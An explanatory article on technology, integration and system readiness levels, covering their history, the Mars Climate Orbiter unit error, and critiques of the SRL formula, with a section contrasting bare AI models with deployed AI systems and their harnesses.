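# Component readiness and system readiness: from engineering maturity scales to the rating of AI models

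## What do readiness levels rate, and what separates an AI model from an AI system?

A technology readiness level (TRL) rates how mature a single technology is, on a scale from 1 to 9. NASA devised the scale in the 1970s to help its managers judge whether a new technology was mature enough to go into a spacecraft. Its use has since spread well beyond space flight. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) lists NATO, the European Union, Boeing and BP among the scale's users.

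Engineers who rated technologies one by one found that mature parts did not always make a mature system, so they added separate scales for the links between parts and for the whole system. A similar problem has come up in AI. Test scores are usually reported under the name of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. But people use a product that combines such a model with tools, stored notes and control software, and the product may perform better or worse than its model's scores would indicate.

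### The TRL scale

Stan Sadin of NASA drew up the first version of the scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set out the nine levels now in general use and gave an example for each.

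Four of the levels show how the scale works. At TRL 1, scientists have observed and reported the basic principles, such as how the strength of a new fibre changes with temperature. At TRL 4, the basic pieces work together in a laboratory. Mankins's example is a new method of flight control that runs partly on a computer and partly on bench equipment, with simulated signals from the vehicle. TRL 6 requires testing a representative model or prototype in a "relevant environment". A radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets must be tested by flying a small working version in space, because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works. At TRL 9, the actual system has worked successfully in real missions. The tests become more realistic as the levels rise, with the technology closer to its final form, more of the surrounding system present, and conditions closer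 to those of real use.

GAO's auditors brought the scale to the US Department of Defense (DoD). For *Best Practices* (1999), they examined 23 technologies from six commercial firms and five weapons programmes, and asked managers to rate how ready each had been when it entered product development. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at that point met their cost, schedule and performance goals or were on the way to meeting them. Defence programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant cost and schedule increases. The key technologies of one anti-armour weapon were at levels 2 and 3 when development began, and its costs grew by 88%. This evidence is only suggestive, because GAO had picked the commercial firms for their success and the managers were rating their own technologies after the fact. GAO recommended that DoD assess maturity this way across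 all its programmes. DoD's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) recounts that DoD formally endorsed TRLs in 2001. US law now requires a demonstration in a relevant environment before a major weapons programme passes one of its main decision points.

A TRL rates a single technology. DoD's assessors rate only a system's "critical technology elements", those on which the system depends and which are new, used in a new way, or otherwise risky. A vehicle with two novel parts and two hundred familiar ones therefore gets two TRLs, neither of which rates the whole vehicle. A part also does not take on the maturity of the system it goes into. If engineers fit a new engine to a launch vehicle that has flown for years, Mankins rates the engine at whatever level its own tests support.

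Experts disagree somewhat about how sharp this limit is. From level 6 upwards the technology has to work inside a prototype or a real system, so the upper levels involve the rest of the system to some degree, and GAO reports that many experts think they already capture integration. Other practitioners told GAO they were uneasy about using ratings of a few technologies to judge a system with numerous components and connections. Sauser (2016) is blunter in *System Readiness Level*, calling the TRL "only a measure of an individual technology". Sauser helped to develop a rival scale for whole systems and so has a stake in the matter, but the way assessors pick their critical elements supports his view.

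### What the numbers mean

TRLs form an *ordinal scale*, one whose numbers give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. The classic example is the hardness of minerals, which Stevens (1946) also uses in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. In 1812 Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals by which could scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. A later test measured how much material a loaded point scrapes away. By that test, one step on Mohs's scale can be an increase in hardness of about 10%, as from fluorite (4) to apatite (5), or a 140-fold increase, as from corundum (9) to diamond (10).

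Relabeling diamond as 500 would keep every mineral in the same rank but greatly change the average of the ten numbers. For this reason, Stevens advised caution with averages on such scales. He did not want to outlaw them, because they often lead to useful results, but he argued that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

By Mankins's own account, the steps of the TRL scale are unequal in cost. He describes the cost of reaching levels 1 and 2 as "very low" and says level 8 is typically the most expensive, with level 9 costing less. Bakke and Haskins calculated how this can affect an average, using two projects with six technologies each. The first project has all six at TRL 6, and the second has them at 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8, so both average 6. When the levels are replaced by weights based on the resources each step takes, the first project averages 2.7 and the second 3.4,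 which makes the uneven project look more mature. Yet the study that first compared these two sets found the uneven one more likely to run late, a risk that neither average reflects.

Assigning a level also takes judgement. Bakke and Haskins describe a 2009 survey in which technology developers and managers saw the same data and chose levels up to three apart. They disagreed partly over the phrase "relevant environment", because the developers tended to think tests in real conditions too expensive, while the managers thought simulations too poor a substitute. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2023), a preprint on how to test such scales, reports no evidence that anyone has established the validity and reliability of NASA's scale. A TRL is best read as a ranked judgement based on test evidence, not as a measurement like length or weight.

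### The parts of an AI coding assistant

An AI coding assistant reads and changes software at a person's request. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a calendar program that gives wrong dates in leap years. The developer types the request into the assistant's interface, which may be a panel in a code editor or a command window.

The assistant is built around the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. Given some text, the weights yield a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. A short routine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This produces only text. The weights cannot open or run the calendar program, and they do not ordinarily change between requests. A *bare model* consists of trained weights that receive a prompt (the input text) and return output, with no tools, outside memory or control loop.

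Ordinary software around the weights does the rest. It first assembles a prompt from the assistant maker's system instructions on behaviour and format, descriptions of the available tools, perhaps some of the developer's files, and the request about leap years. The model may reply with a line in an agreed format that stands for a command, such as running the program's tests. The software recognises the line, runs the tests, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. The next reply may be a change to a file, and the one after that a command to rerun the tests. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

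Memory also depends on the software. The weights store nothing from the last call, so with each new call the software has to supply any earlier material that should inform the reply, such as the conversation so far or notes it saved to a file last week. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software may use *compaction*, replacing the history with a shorter version so that the model can continue working. If the shorter version omits that an earlier repair broke something else, the model may well propose the same repair again.

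Engineers usually call this surrounding software the *harness*, though some say "scaffold". It sets the model's instructions, tools, memory and control loop. Safeguards can be in several parts of the system. Training can make the model likely to refuse dangerous requests, a separate filter may screen inputs and outputs, and the harness may hold back a command that deletes files until the developer approves it. The *deployed system* is the model, harness, tools, safeguards and interface together, as people use them. Two companies can sell quite different deployed systems that use the same model, and a company can alter its system overnight without changing the model's weights.

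A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and published tables usually list the scores under the names of models. That labeling is nearly right for a test made of short questions, because the harness does little. But a test in which the AI must act over many steps can't run without a harness, so its score describes the model together with whatever harness the tester chose. That combination is seldom the whole deployed system.

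The difference can be large. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of game-like tasks, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's own minimal harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for preserving and compacting context, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a trade-press report. Even the lower score is not strictly for the bare model, because the minimal harness lets the model carry notes from one request to the next.

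### Capability and readiness

Several researchers and companies have proposed levels for rating progress towards or beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common but loosely defined term for an AI that could match people across most intellectual work. These schemes generally rank AI by what it can do, often compared with human performance, whereas a technology readiness level (TRL) ranks a technology by how far its developers have tested and proven it.

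How capable something is at its best and how ready it is for dependable use are separate questions. To answer the first, an evaluator tries different prompts and tools, allows repeated attempts and looks at the best performance. AI researchers call this *elicitation*. Someone who relies on an AI assistant every day needs to know other things, such as how often it fails, how badly, and whether anyone would notice. An assistant that gets 95 out of 100 small changes right may look impressive in a demonstration, but if its errors are independent, it will complete a job of twenty such changes without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

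The DoD guidebook requires a relevant environment to be a set of stressing conditions that represents the full range of intended uses, so a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions are not enough. It expects software at TRL 9 to be fully integrated with the systems already in operation and to have a record of successful use, verified documentation, engineers to support it and a process for fixing defects. None of these criteria concerns how difficult the software's task is, so a spelling checker could meet them all.

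A high TRL indicates little about how much a technology can do, and it does not establish whether the technology is worth having. According to the guidebook, TRLs do not measure whether a design is valid. In 1999, GAO found that the Ford team developing a Jaguar car had turned down a night vision system at TRL 8 because it missed its cost target. The scale also leaves out the people who will operate the technology, so DoD adopted a separate standard for "human readiness levels" in August 2025 (DoD, 2025).

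Unlike peak capability, readiness also depends on the intended use. A coding assistant may be ready for a developer who reads every change before accepting it, but far from ready to work unattended on a bank's payment software. Its weights and the hardest bug it has fixed are the same in both cases.

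## Why did mature components need a separate scale for their integration?

A TRL rates one technology at a time, so a spacecraft can have ten highly rated parts and still fail where two of them connect. In 2006 four researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, led by Brian Sauser, the TRL critic quoted earlier, proposed a second scale. An *integration readiness level* (IRL) rates the maturity of the link between two technologies.

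Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2006), in *Determining System Interoperability using an Integration Readiness Level*, noted that Mankins's definition of the TRL does not cover how technologies are integrated, the risks of integrating them, or whether the resulting system is ready. They still credited the TRL with being quick to apply and easy to repeat, and with bringing people together to discuss a system's other problems.

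Two technologies at TRL 9 have each worked in real missions, possibly for years, but engineers can still integrate them badly. Suppose a satellite receiver reports height above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, while the autopilot is designed to use height above sea level. Both may work perfectly, but the aircraft will still fly at the wrong height. A high TRL may also just mean that a technology is old. Sauser's group pointed out that a newer, less mature part may meet the system's requirements better.

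According to *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009), DoD guidance on readiness assessments took for granted that critical technologies would be suitable for integration into the larger system. People who use TRLs also seem to see integration as a problem. *Integration Readiness levels Evaluation and Systems Architecture* (Jesus and Chagas, 2018), a literature review, describes a survey by other researchers that asked TRL users in several industries which of fifteen known problems with the scale mattered most. The top four all concerned system complexity and included the integration between technologies and the maturity of interfaces.

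British defence researchers had already worked on the problem. In 2005 T. Dowling and T. Pardoe of QinetiQ, a defence technology company, wrote a report for the Ministry of Defence on "technology insertion", which means putting new technology into a system. Its metrics included an "integration maturity level", which the Stevens researchers acknowledged building on. The ministry also had a nine-step scale for whole systems, which followed a project from user requirements through design, integration and testing to delivery into service. *A System Maturity Index for Decision Support in Life Cycle Acquisition* (Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez, 2007) describes that scale as a tool for assessing a system's maturity and reporting it consistently. The scale tracked a whole project's progress, whereas an IRL rates one particular link.

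### From network layers to integration levels

The first IRL scale had seven levels because it was based on the seven layers of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, a standard description of how computers exchange data. The physical layer carries signals over a cable or by radio. The data link layer moves data between directly connected devices, and the network layer finds a route across several networks. The transport layer handles reliable delivery, the session layer opens and closes the exchange, and the presentation layer converts data from one format to another. The application layer provides network services to programs such as email.

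The table below illustrates the IRLs with an invented example, a wind sensor that must send readings to a tower crane's controller so that the crane stops in high winds. The last column gives the OSI layer with the same number.

| IRL | What the link requires | Sensor and crane | OSI layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers have chosen a medium for the connection | A cable will join sensor and controller | Physical |
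| 2 | The technologies can influence each other through it | A signal from the sensor produces a response in the controller | Data link |
| 3 | They share a common language and exchange data that both can interpret | The controller recognises "30" as a wind reading | Network |
| 4 | The data received match the data sent, and there is a way to check | The controller detects a corrupted reading | Transport |
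| 5 | At least one side can establish, manage and end the connection | The controller can start, restart and stop the readings | Session |
| 6 | They can specify what they exchange, label its units and translate it | The reading carries the label "knots", and the controller converts it to metres per second | Presentation |
| 7 | The link meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability | Tests confirm that readings arrive soon enough to stop the crane | Application |
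| 8 | The link works in a demonstration in the system's environment | The pair stops a real crane in high wind | None |
| 9 | The link has worked in actual operations | Building sites have used the pair successfully | None |

Sauser and colleagues wrote in 2009 that many failed integrations never get past level 3 because engineers assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information.

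The IRLs match the OSI model closely at levels 4 to 6 and loosely elsewhere. IRL 3, for example, requires a common language, which has little to do with the routing across networks that happens at OSI layer 3. IRL 7 depends on test results, which no network layer supplies. More fundamentally, the layers of a working network all operate together, whereas the IRLs are stages that a link is supposed to reach one after another.

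Some critics thought networking was the wrong model for integration. Jimenez and Mavris (2014), in *Characterization of Technology Integration Based on Technology Readiness Levels*, agreed that the usual ways of assigning TRLs handle integration only implicitly or incorrectly. But Jesus and Chagas report that Jimenez and Mavris found the IRL scale too specific to data management and suggested using the TRL scale alone. For example, a bolted joint between a wing and a fuselage has to carry loads and survive vibration, but it has no communication session to open or close. Other researchers revised the IRL definitions in 2015 and 2016 to follow the usual course of systems development more closely, and Jesus and Chagas regard these revisions as an answer to the criticism.

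The researchers had already added levels 8 and 9 by September 2007. Ryan Gove, one of the four Stevens researchers, and colleagues drew up four requirements for an integration scale. It had to apply specifically to the link between components, reduce the uncertainty of joining them, take account of the system's requirements, and suit both new systems and upgrades to old ones. They then checked three existing metrics and their own seven-level scale against these four requirements. None met all four, so they modified their scale.

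The two additions closely follow TRLs 8 and 9. A link at level 7 meets its requirements, but it may not yet have worked in the environment of the full system. The demonstration at level 8 can expose defects that appear only when the two technologies interact in that environment. Level 9 requires success in real missions, and the component technologies must also reach TRL 9.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

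The group's main example was the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite that left Earth on 11 December 1998 and disappeared as it reached Mars on 23 September 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) can be used to check how well the example fits the scale.

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Pressure from sunlight on its lopsided solar array built up momentum in the wheels, and the spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also changed its course slightly. A ground program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") calculated the size of each push and wrote the result to a file. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used data from that file to estimate the trajectory.

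SM_FORCES wrote the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) to the file in pound-seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45.

Each error was small, but the firings took place 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. The last planned course correction should have brought the spacecraft to within 226 km of the surface on its first pass. Engineers later redid the calculation with corrected values and got 57 km, which was below the 80 km they considered the lowest survivable altitude.

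Sauser and colleagues rated the two technologies at TRL 8 and TRL 9 and the link between them at IRL 5. They reasoned that the link had reached at least level 3, because the two sides had a compatible way of exchanging data, but not level 6, which requires them to translate and structure it. They did not have the details of the transfer, and "for reasons of simplicity" they assumed that it met levels 4 and 5. The group's fuller definitions mention unit labels at level 6. If the file had marked its values as pound-seconds and the navigation software had been able to convert them, the link would have met that part of the definition, and the navigators would have had the right impulses.

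NASA's findings fit this account only in part. Sauser's group placed the link between the ground software and the orbiter, but according to NASA, the faulty file passed between programs on Earth, and the orbiter's own software used metric units correctly. The difference matters because an assessor has to list the links before assigning IRLs to them. A careful rating of the ground-to-spacecraft link could have missed the one that failed. Ten components can have as many as 45 links between pairs.

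A written interface specification set both the file's format and its units, but the software's developers did not follow it. Unit labels inside the file would have helped only if they were correct. A programmer who believed that the output met the specification might well have made the program print "newton-seconds" next to a value in pound-seconds.

### Would an IRL assessment have caught the error?

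In 2006 the Stevens researchers suggested that trying to raise the link's IRL might have led engineers to discover the fault. Three years later Sauser and colleagues made a stronger claim. They reported that Gove's team had applied the IRL and other integration metrics to the orbiter, the failed Ariane 5 rocket and two projects to service the Hubble Space Telescope. In their account, the IRL would have highlighted the weak links, while the other metrics would not have identified the root causes. But the researchers already knew what had gone wrong with the orbiter and the rocket, and it is much easier to give a link a low rating once an investigation has found the fault in it.

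In 1998, an assessor's rating of the link would have depended on the evidence they asked for. The specification clearly stated the units, so an assessor who relied on documents might have passed the link on that point. One who insisted on test results would have had to stop below level 7. NASA found that nobody appeared to have tested the small-forces software from end to end, and that engineers had verified the ground interfaces incompletely or with too little rigour. The missing test could have been as simple as giving the program a known thruster firing, working out the impulse by hand in newton-seconds, and comparing the two numbers.

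The orbiter's flight also provides some evidence against the 2006 claim. For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied on emails from the contractor about when the thrusters had fired and estimated the effects themselves. By the scale's definitions, a link that did not deliver usable data had barely reached level 3, so IRL 5 was a generous rating for it at launch. Engineers then repaired the files, and the navigators began to use them in April 1999. The link was now more mature, but the files still used the wrong units.

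The navigators noticed within about a week that the files seemed to understate the effect of the firings. They had trouble confirming this because their measurements recorded motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. They could have checked the files against the velocity changes that the spacecraft calculated and sent to Earth, but they did not learn about those data until long after launch. They also raised the discrepancies by email instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting problems.

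Edward Stone, then JPL's director, emphasized these missed chances in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, where he blamed the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". For a sister spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, NASA's board recommended an audit of all data passing between the navigation and spacecraft teams to confirm that the data met the specification. It also wanted the people who would use the ground software to sign off on it.

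An IRL assessment could therefore have caught the error in advance only if it had led someone to run such a test or comparison. It might have done so, since a rule that every link must reach level 7 before launch would have given engineers a reason to ask for the missing results. But the rating itself would have shown only that nobody had verified the link. The case for IRLs as an early warning would be much stronger if assessors had rated links before the projects' outcomes were known, and the low-rated links had then failed more often.

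### How consistently can assessors assign a level?

The best way to find out would be to give several assessors the same links and compare the levels they choose. In 2009, Sauser and colleagues took a less direct approach. They compiled 79 criteria, such as completed diagrams, plans and tests, and assigned each to one of the nine levels. They then asked 33 experts from government and industry how much each criterion mattered. A criterion was "critical" if an assessor could not determine the level without it.

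The experts agreed most near the top of the scale. At level 8, 85% rated it critical that all the integrated systems meet the overall requirements in an operational environment. At level 1, 58% rated the leading criterion critical. No criterion at levels 3 to 6 was rated critical by a majority, and the highest figure at level 4 was only 27%. The researchers attributed the lack of clarity at levels 4 and 5 to the variety of projects, since an untried design needs different work from a familiar one. This lack of agreement leaves assessors without a shared test of whether a link has reached one of the middle levels, such as level 5, where the Stevens group had placed the orbiter's link.

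One criterion at level 3 was that engineers had identified and documented the units of the data. Only two of the experts (6%) called it critical, although another 45% thought that an assessment without it would deserve only low to medium confidence. By comparison, 61% called end-to-end testing, at level 7, critical. This ordering makes some sense given the orbiter, whose engineers had documented the units but had apparently not done the test. Units also appear in the scale at level 6, as labels. The researchers acknowledged that respondents may have understood the criteria differently and that some criteria may belong at other levels.

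TRL assessors have disagreed with one another, and Jesus and Chagas recount a 2004 critique that development teams usually rated their own work. The IRL has no safeguard against either problem, which is further reason for caution. Sauser himself told a workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024), that readiness levels tend to be "soft metrics", which rest on subjective judgement and need a written rationale. Jane Pinelis, one of the organisers, thought an IRL might have too many dimensions to characterise any specific technology easily.

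Official adoption of IRLs has been modest. The US Army, which asked for the workshop, does not formally use them. Some groups at NASA do, but the TRL is the only readiness scale in agency policy. NASA engineers judge integration by rigorous testing and interface control documents, which set out what each side of a link must provide. One workshop participant asked why DoD could not just expand its TRL guidance, which already mentions integration many times. Robert Larino, a DoD official, replied that separate measures break a complex system into more manageable parts, and he warned against putting too much into a single number.

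Sauser proposes making the levels more objective by tying each one to "artifacts", the models and documents that engineers already produce. He expects this to add little cost. The choice of artifacts would matter a great deal, since the orbiter project could have produced its interface specification on request but had no end-to-end test report.

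## How is a system readiness level calculated, and does the number mean anything?

A system of ten technologies has ten TRLs and as many as 45 IRLs, which is a lot for a programme manager to weigh when deciding whether the system is ready for production. The Stevens researchers therefore proposed a *system readiness level* (SRL), a single rating for the system that assessors compute from its TRLs and IRLs. The British Ministry of Defence used the same name for its nine-step scale, which does not involve this calculation.

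### From five levels to a formula

The 2006 version had five levels, one for each phase of a US defence acquisition programme. SRL 1 covered refining the concept, and SRL 5 covered operating and supporting the finished system. To calibrate the levels, the researchers surveyed 30 experts about 26 systems that had only two parts each. The response rate was 33%, so the calibration seems to rest on the opinions of about ten people. A system with two parts has only one link, so the experts did not have to judge how much one bad link should count in a system with many good ones.

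Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2008), in *A system maturity index for the systems engineering life cycle*, introduced an index that works for any number of technologies. A year later Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, published a revised version, with these steps:

1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the top level becomes 1.
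2. For one technology, take each neighbour it connects to and multiply the neighbour's scaled TRL by the scaled IRL of the link. Add these products to the technology's own scaled TRL.
3. Divide the total by the number of links the technology has, counting one link to itself. This gives the technology's score.
4. Do the same for every technology and average the scores. The average is the SRL of the system.

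In symbols, technology *i* in a system of *n* technologies has the score

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) / mᵢ

where mᵢ is its number of links, including the one to itself. The sums in brackets are what one gets by multiplying the matrix of IRLs by the column of TRLs, and for this reason people often call it the matrix formula.

The formula needs a value for the link between a technology and itself. The researchers set it at 9, so a technology's own TRL enters its score at full weight. They justified the choice by analogy with a person who integrates the parts of their personality into an intact whole. A pair of technologies with no planned link gets an IRL of 0. The 2008 version gave such pairs a 9, but the researchers found that this raised the whole index.

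### A system with three technologies

In *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez demonstrated the method on an imaginary "System Alpha" with three technologies. The first is at TRL 9 and the other two are at TRL 6. The link between the first and second has barely begun, at IRL 1. The link between the second and third is at IRL 7, and the first and third have no link.

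| Technology | Scaled TRL | Sum | Links, with itself | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 + (0.11 × 0.67) = 1.07 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 | (0.11 × 1.00) + 0.67 + (0.78 × 0.67) = 1.30 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.67 | (0.78 × 0.67) + 0.67 = 1.19 | 2 | 0.59 |

The system's SRL is 0.52, the average of the three scores. The second technology scores lowest because its integration with the mature first technology has barely begun, so the first technology's maturity adds almost nothing to its score. The first technology scores only 0.54 for the same reason, even though it has flown successfully in real missions.

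A technology's score therefore describes the technology together with its links and neighbours. In their 2009 report, Sauser and colleagues worked through a system of 20 technologies for US Navy ships, using made-up ratings. Technology 11 had a TRL of 9 but a score of only 0.58. They attributed the gap to its two links, both at IRL 5, but its neighbours also lowered the score. The published total for that row implies that both neighbours are at TRL 6. If they had been at TRL 9, with the same links, the score would have been 0.70. A manager who responded to the low score by spending money on technology 11 or its links might do better to spend it on the neighbours.

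### Which phase is the system in?

The researchers matched ranges of SRL values to acquisition phases so that an SRL could be used to give advice. The slides by Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez contain two sets of ranges, and the 2009 report uses the first.

| Phase | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Concept refinement | 0.10–0.39 | 0.10–0.39 |
| Technology development | 0.40–0.59 | 0.40–0.59 |
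| System development and demonstration | 0.60–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Production | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Operations and support | 0.90–1.00 | 0.77–1.00 |

The Navy example's SRL of 0.76 places it in system development and demonstration by the first set and in production by the second. Rounding can also move a result across a boundary. The slides give System Alpha's third technology a score of 0.60, the bottom of the development phase, because they halve the rounded figure 1.19 and round again. Without the intermediate rounding, the score is 0.593, which rounds to 0.59 and falls in the previous phase.

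According to Sauser and colleagues, the first set came from a sensitivity analysis with sample systems, and field verification was still under way. They advised organisations to judge how scores match phases based on their own circumstances. They also defended letting a system enter production with an SRL well below 1, because many military and space systems can only be proven in their real environment after deployment.

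The score also depends on how many parts the assessor divides the system into. If every technology is at TRL 5 and every link at IRL 5, a system of two technologies has an SRL of 0.43, which falls in the technology development phase. A system of ten technologies, all linked to one another, has an SRL of 0.33, which falls in the concept refinement phase. The score is lower because each technology's own TRL has less weight in the larger system and the discounted TRLs of its neighbours have more. The researchers accepted that the SRLs of two different systems cannot be compared, and likened doing so to comparing a physics student's grade average with a biology student's. But using one table of phases for all systems assumes that 0.76 means roughly the same thing for each of them.

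### Kujawski's objections

In October 2010 Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, which had sponsored some of the Stevens research, criticised the index at a defence industry conference. *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010) called it "misleading and therefore worse than useless" and urged programmes to stop using it.

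Kujawski (2013), in the journal article *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objects mainly to arithmetic on ordinal scales, which he calls "meaningless". The distances between levels are unknown, so there is no basis for multiplying a TRL by an IRL. For example, a neighbour at TRL 9 over a link at IRL 2 and a neighbour at TRL 6 over a link at IRL 3 both give a product of 18, so the formula treats them as equal. The first is a proven technology that can barely signal to the other side, while the second is a tested prototype that already shares a common language with the other side. Nothing in the two scales shows that these situations are equally advanced.

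Members of the Stevens group had defended the approach in a 2009 article by pointing to three established methods that also calculate with ratings: the risk priority number, which engineers use to rank possible failures by multiplying scores for properties such as severity; the analytic hierarchy process, which derives priorities from comparisons between pairs of options; and the grade point average. Kujawski replied that critics had already called the risk priority number inconsistent because it multiplies ranks, and that the SRL does not use the pairwise comparisons on which the hierarchy process depends. Grade averages add ranks but do not multiply them. He added that the effort of taking a sensor from TRL 5 to TRL 7 has no fixed relation to the effort of doing so for a power system.

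The objection is strong, but the SRL still provides some information. As long as the list of links stays the same, raising any TRL or IRL raises the index. If a system's SRL goes from 0.52 to 0.58 and nobody has edited the map of links, at least one rating must have gone up. But when some ratings rise and others fall, or when a manager compares two possible investments, the result depends on the assumed distances between levels. Averaging TRLs has the same problem. If every technology has a link at IRL 9 to every other, the SRL equals the average TRL divided by 9, so the two six-technology projects that Bakke and Haskins compared would both get 0.67, despite their difference in risk.

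Kujawski also used System Alpha to show that the component scores can behave oddly. He added a perfect link, at IRL 9, between the first and third technologies and changed nothing else. The SRL of the system rose from 0.52 to 0.58, and the score of the third technology rose from 0.59 to 0.73. That is higher than its own scaled TRL of 0.67, so the technology was rated more ready as part of the system than by itself. This happened because the new link gave it full credit for a neighbour at TRL 9. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez note on their slides that the score was only meant to describe a technology together with its links. But the 2009 report uses these scores to decide which technologies are ahead of the system and which are behind, and for that purpose a score above the technology's own TRL is misleading.

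### How an average can hide a failing link

The link between the first and second technologies stayed at IRL 1 in both versions of Kujawski's example. An engineer would probably want to know this first, but it cannot be inferred from the figure of 0.58.

The effect is worse in systems that are otherwise mature. If three technologies are all at TRL 9 and all connected, with two links at IRL 9 and the third at IRL 1, the SRL is 0.80. That is high enough for production under the first set of ranges, although two of the three parts have no working connection to each other. With ten technologies at TRL 9 and one of their 45 links at IRL 1, the SRL is 0.98 if the other links are at IRL 9. A bad link lowers the SRL less as the number of good links grows, even though a single bad link can cause the loss of a whole system, as it did with the Mars Climate Orbiter.

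Leaving a link off the map can raise the score even more. In the version of System Alpha with three links, an assessor who overlooked the one at IRL 1 would calculate an SRL of 0.72 instead of 0.58. An assessor could plausibly overlook a link, since even the Stevens researchers put the orbiter's faulty link in the wrong place.

Kujawski compared the SRL with mortgage bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, quoting Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*. A pool of borrowers who all had a credit score of 615 was much safer than one in which half had 550 and half had 680. Both pools average 615, so people who looked only at the average missed the difference.

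The Stevens researchers' own planning example, a proposed robot to service the Hubble Space Telescope, shows what can happen when managers aim for a target SRL. The system has six technologies and seven links between them. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez used an optimisation model to find the cheapest way to reach a higher SRL each year for five years. One link joins the technology for approaching the telescope with the technology for grappling it. In the cheapest plan, this link starts at IRL 2 and is still there after two years, when the system's SRL has reached 0.69. After four years the link is at IRL 5, although the SRL is 0.896, almost at the threshold of the operations phase. The link reaches IRL 9 only in the last year, when everything else also reaches level 9. Because the target was an average, the plan could postpone expensive links and raise the SRL through other improvements. It therefore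 leaves the integration of approach and grappling, which must work together at the telescope, until near the end. A real programme would presumably add other constraints, such as a minimum level for each link.

### Minimums and counts

Kujawski proposed two simpler summaries. The first is a table that counts how many technologies and links are at each level. For System Alpha without the added link, it looks like this:

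| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies (TRL) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Links (IRL) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second is the lowest TRL paired with the lowest IRL, here (6, 1). Finding a minimum requires only an order, so it is valid on an ordinal scale. Keeping the two numbers separate also avoids assuming that IRL 6 is as mature as TRL 6. The pair shows that the weakest link is at level 1, and adding a perfect link elsewhere does not change the pair.

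Sauser and colleagues had considered a similar idea in 2009, that a system is only as ready as its lowest-scoring technology. They rejected it because it would hide technologies that are developing faster than the rest. In the Navy example, four of the 20 technologies were at least one phase ahead of the system, and they suggested that a manager could temporarily move money from these to the ones that lagged. They also advised against judging a system by the composite number alone, and offered the individual scores and a standard deviation as well. Their concern about hiding fast-developing technologies is a good reason to show managers all the ratings, but it does little to support the average, which hides both the fast technologies and the slow ones. Kujawski's table of counts would show both.

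A better argument for averaging is that ratings contain errors. When assessors give IRLs to 45 links, the lowest may come from one unduly harsh judgement, and the minimum would then misrepresent the whole system. An average is much less sensitive to a single mistake. It also rises as components improve, while the minimums can stay the same through years of useful work. If engineers bring System Alpha's third technology from TRL 6 to TRL 9, the pair stays at (6, 1), because the second technology is still at TRL 6 and the worst link is still at IRL 1.

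Whether to use the minimum or the average depends on what the number is for. The minimum is the safer guide for a decision to launch or to start production, because one unverified link can be enough to cause a failure, while a harsh rating only leads to a second look at that link. An average makes more sense as a rough record of one system's progress over time, if people keep the list of links fixed and do not use the average to approve anything. Neither is a forecast. Kujawski said that the counts and minimums do not estimate the cost or time needed to reach the next phase, and he wanted programmes to analyse those risks quantitatively instead.

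### Replies and repairs

Before the conference, Kujawski sent his slides to Sauser, who replied by email on 2 September 2010. In the excerpts that Kujawski showed his audience, Sauser wrote that his group could "equally present counter arguments" but did not give any. He wrote that the SRL had been "working well with all of our customers and stakeholders" and offered to put Kujawski in touch with them. According to Kujawski, he asked for the contact details and did not get them.

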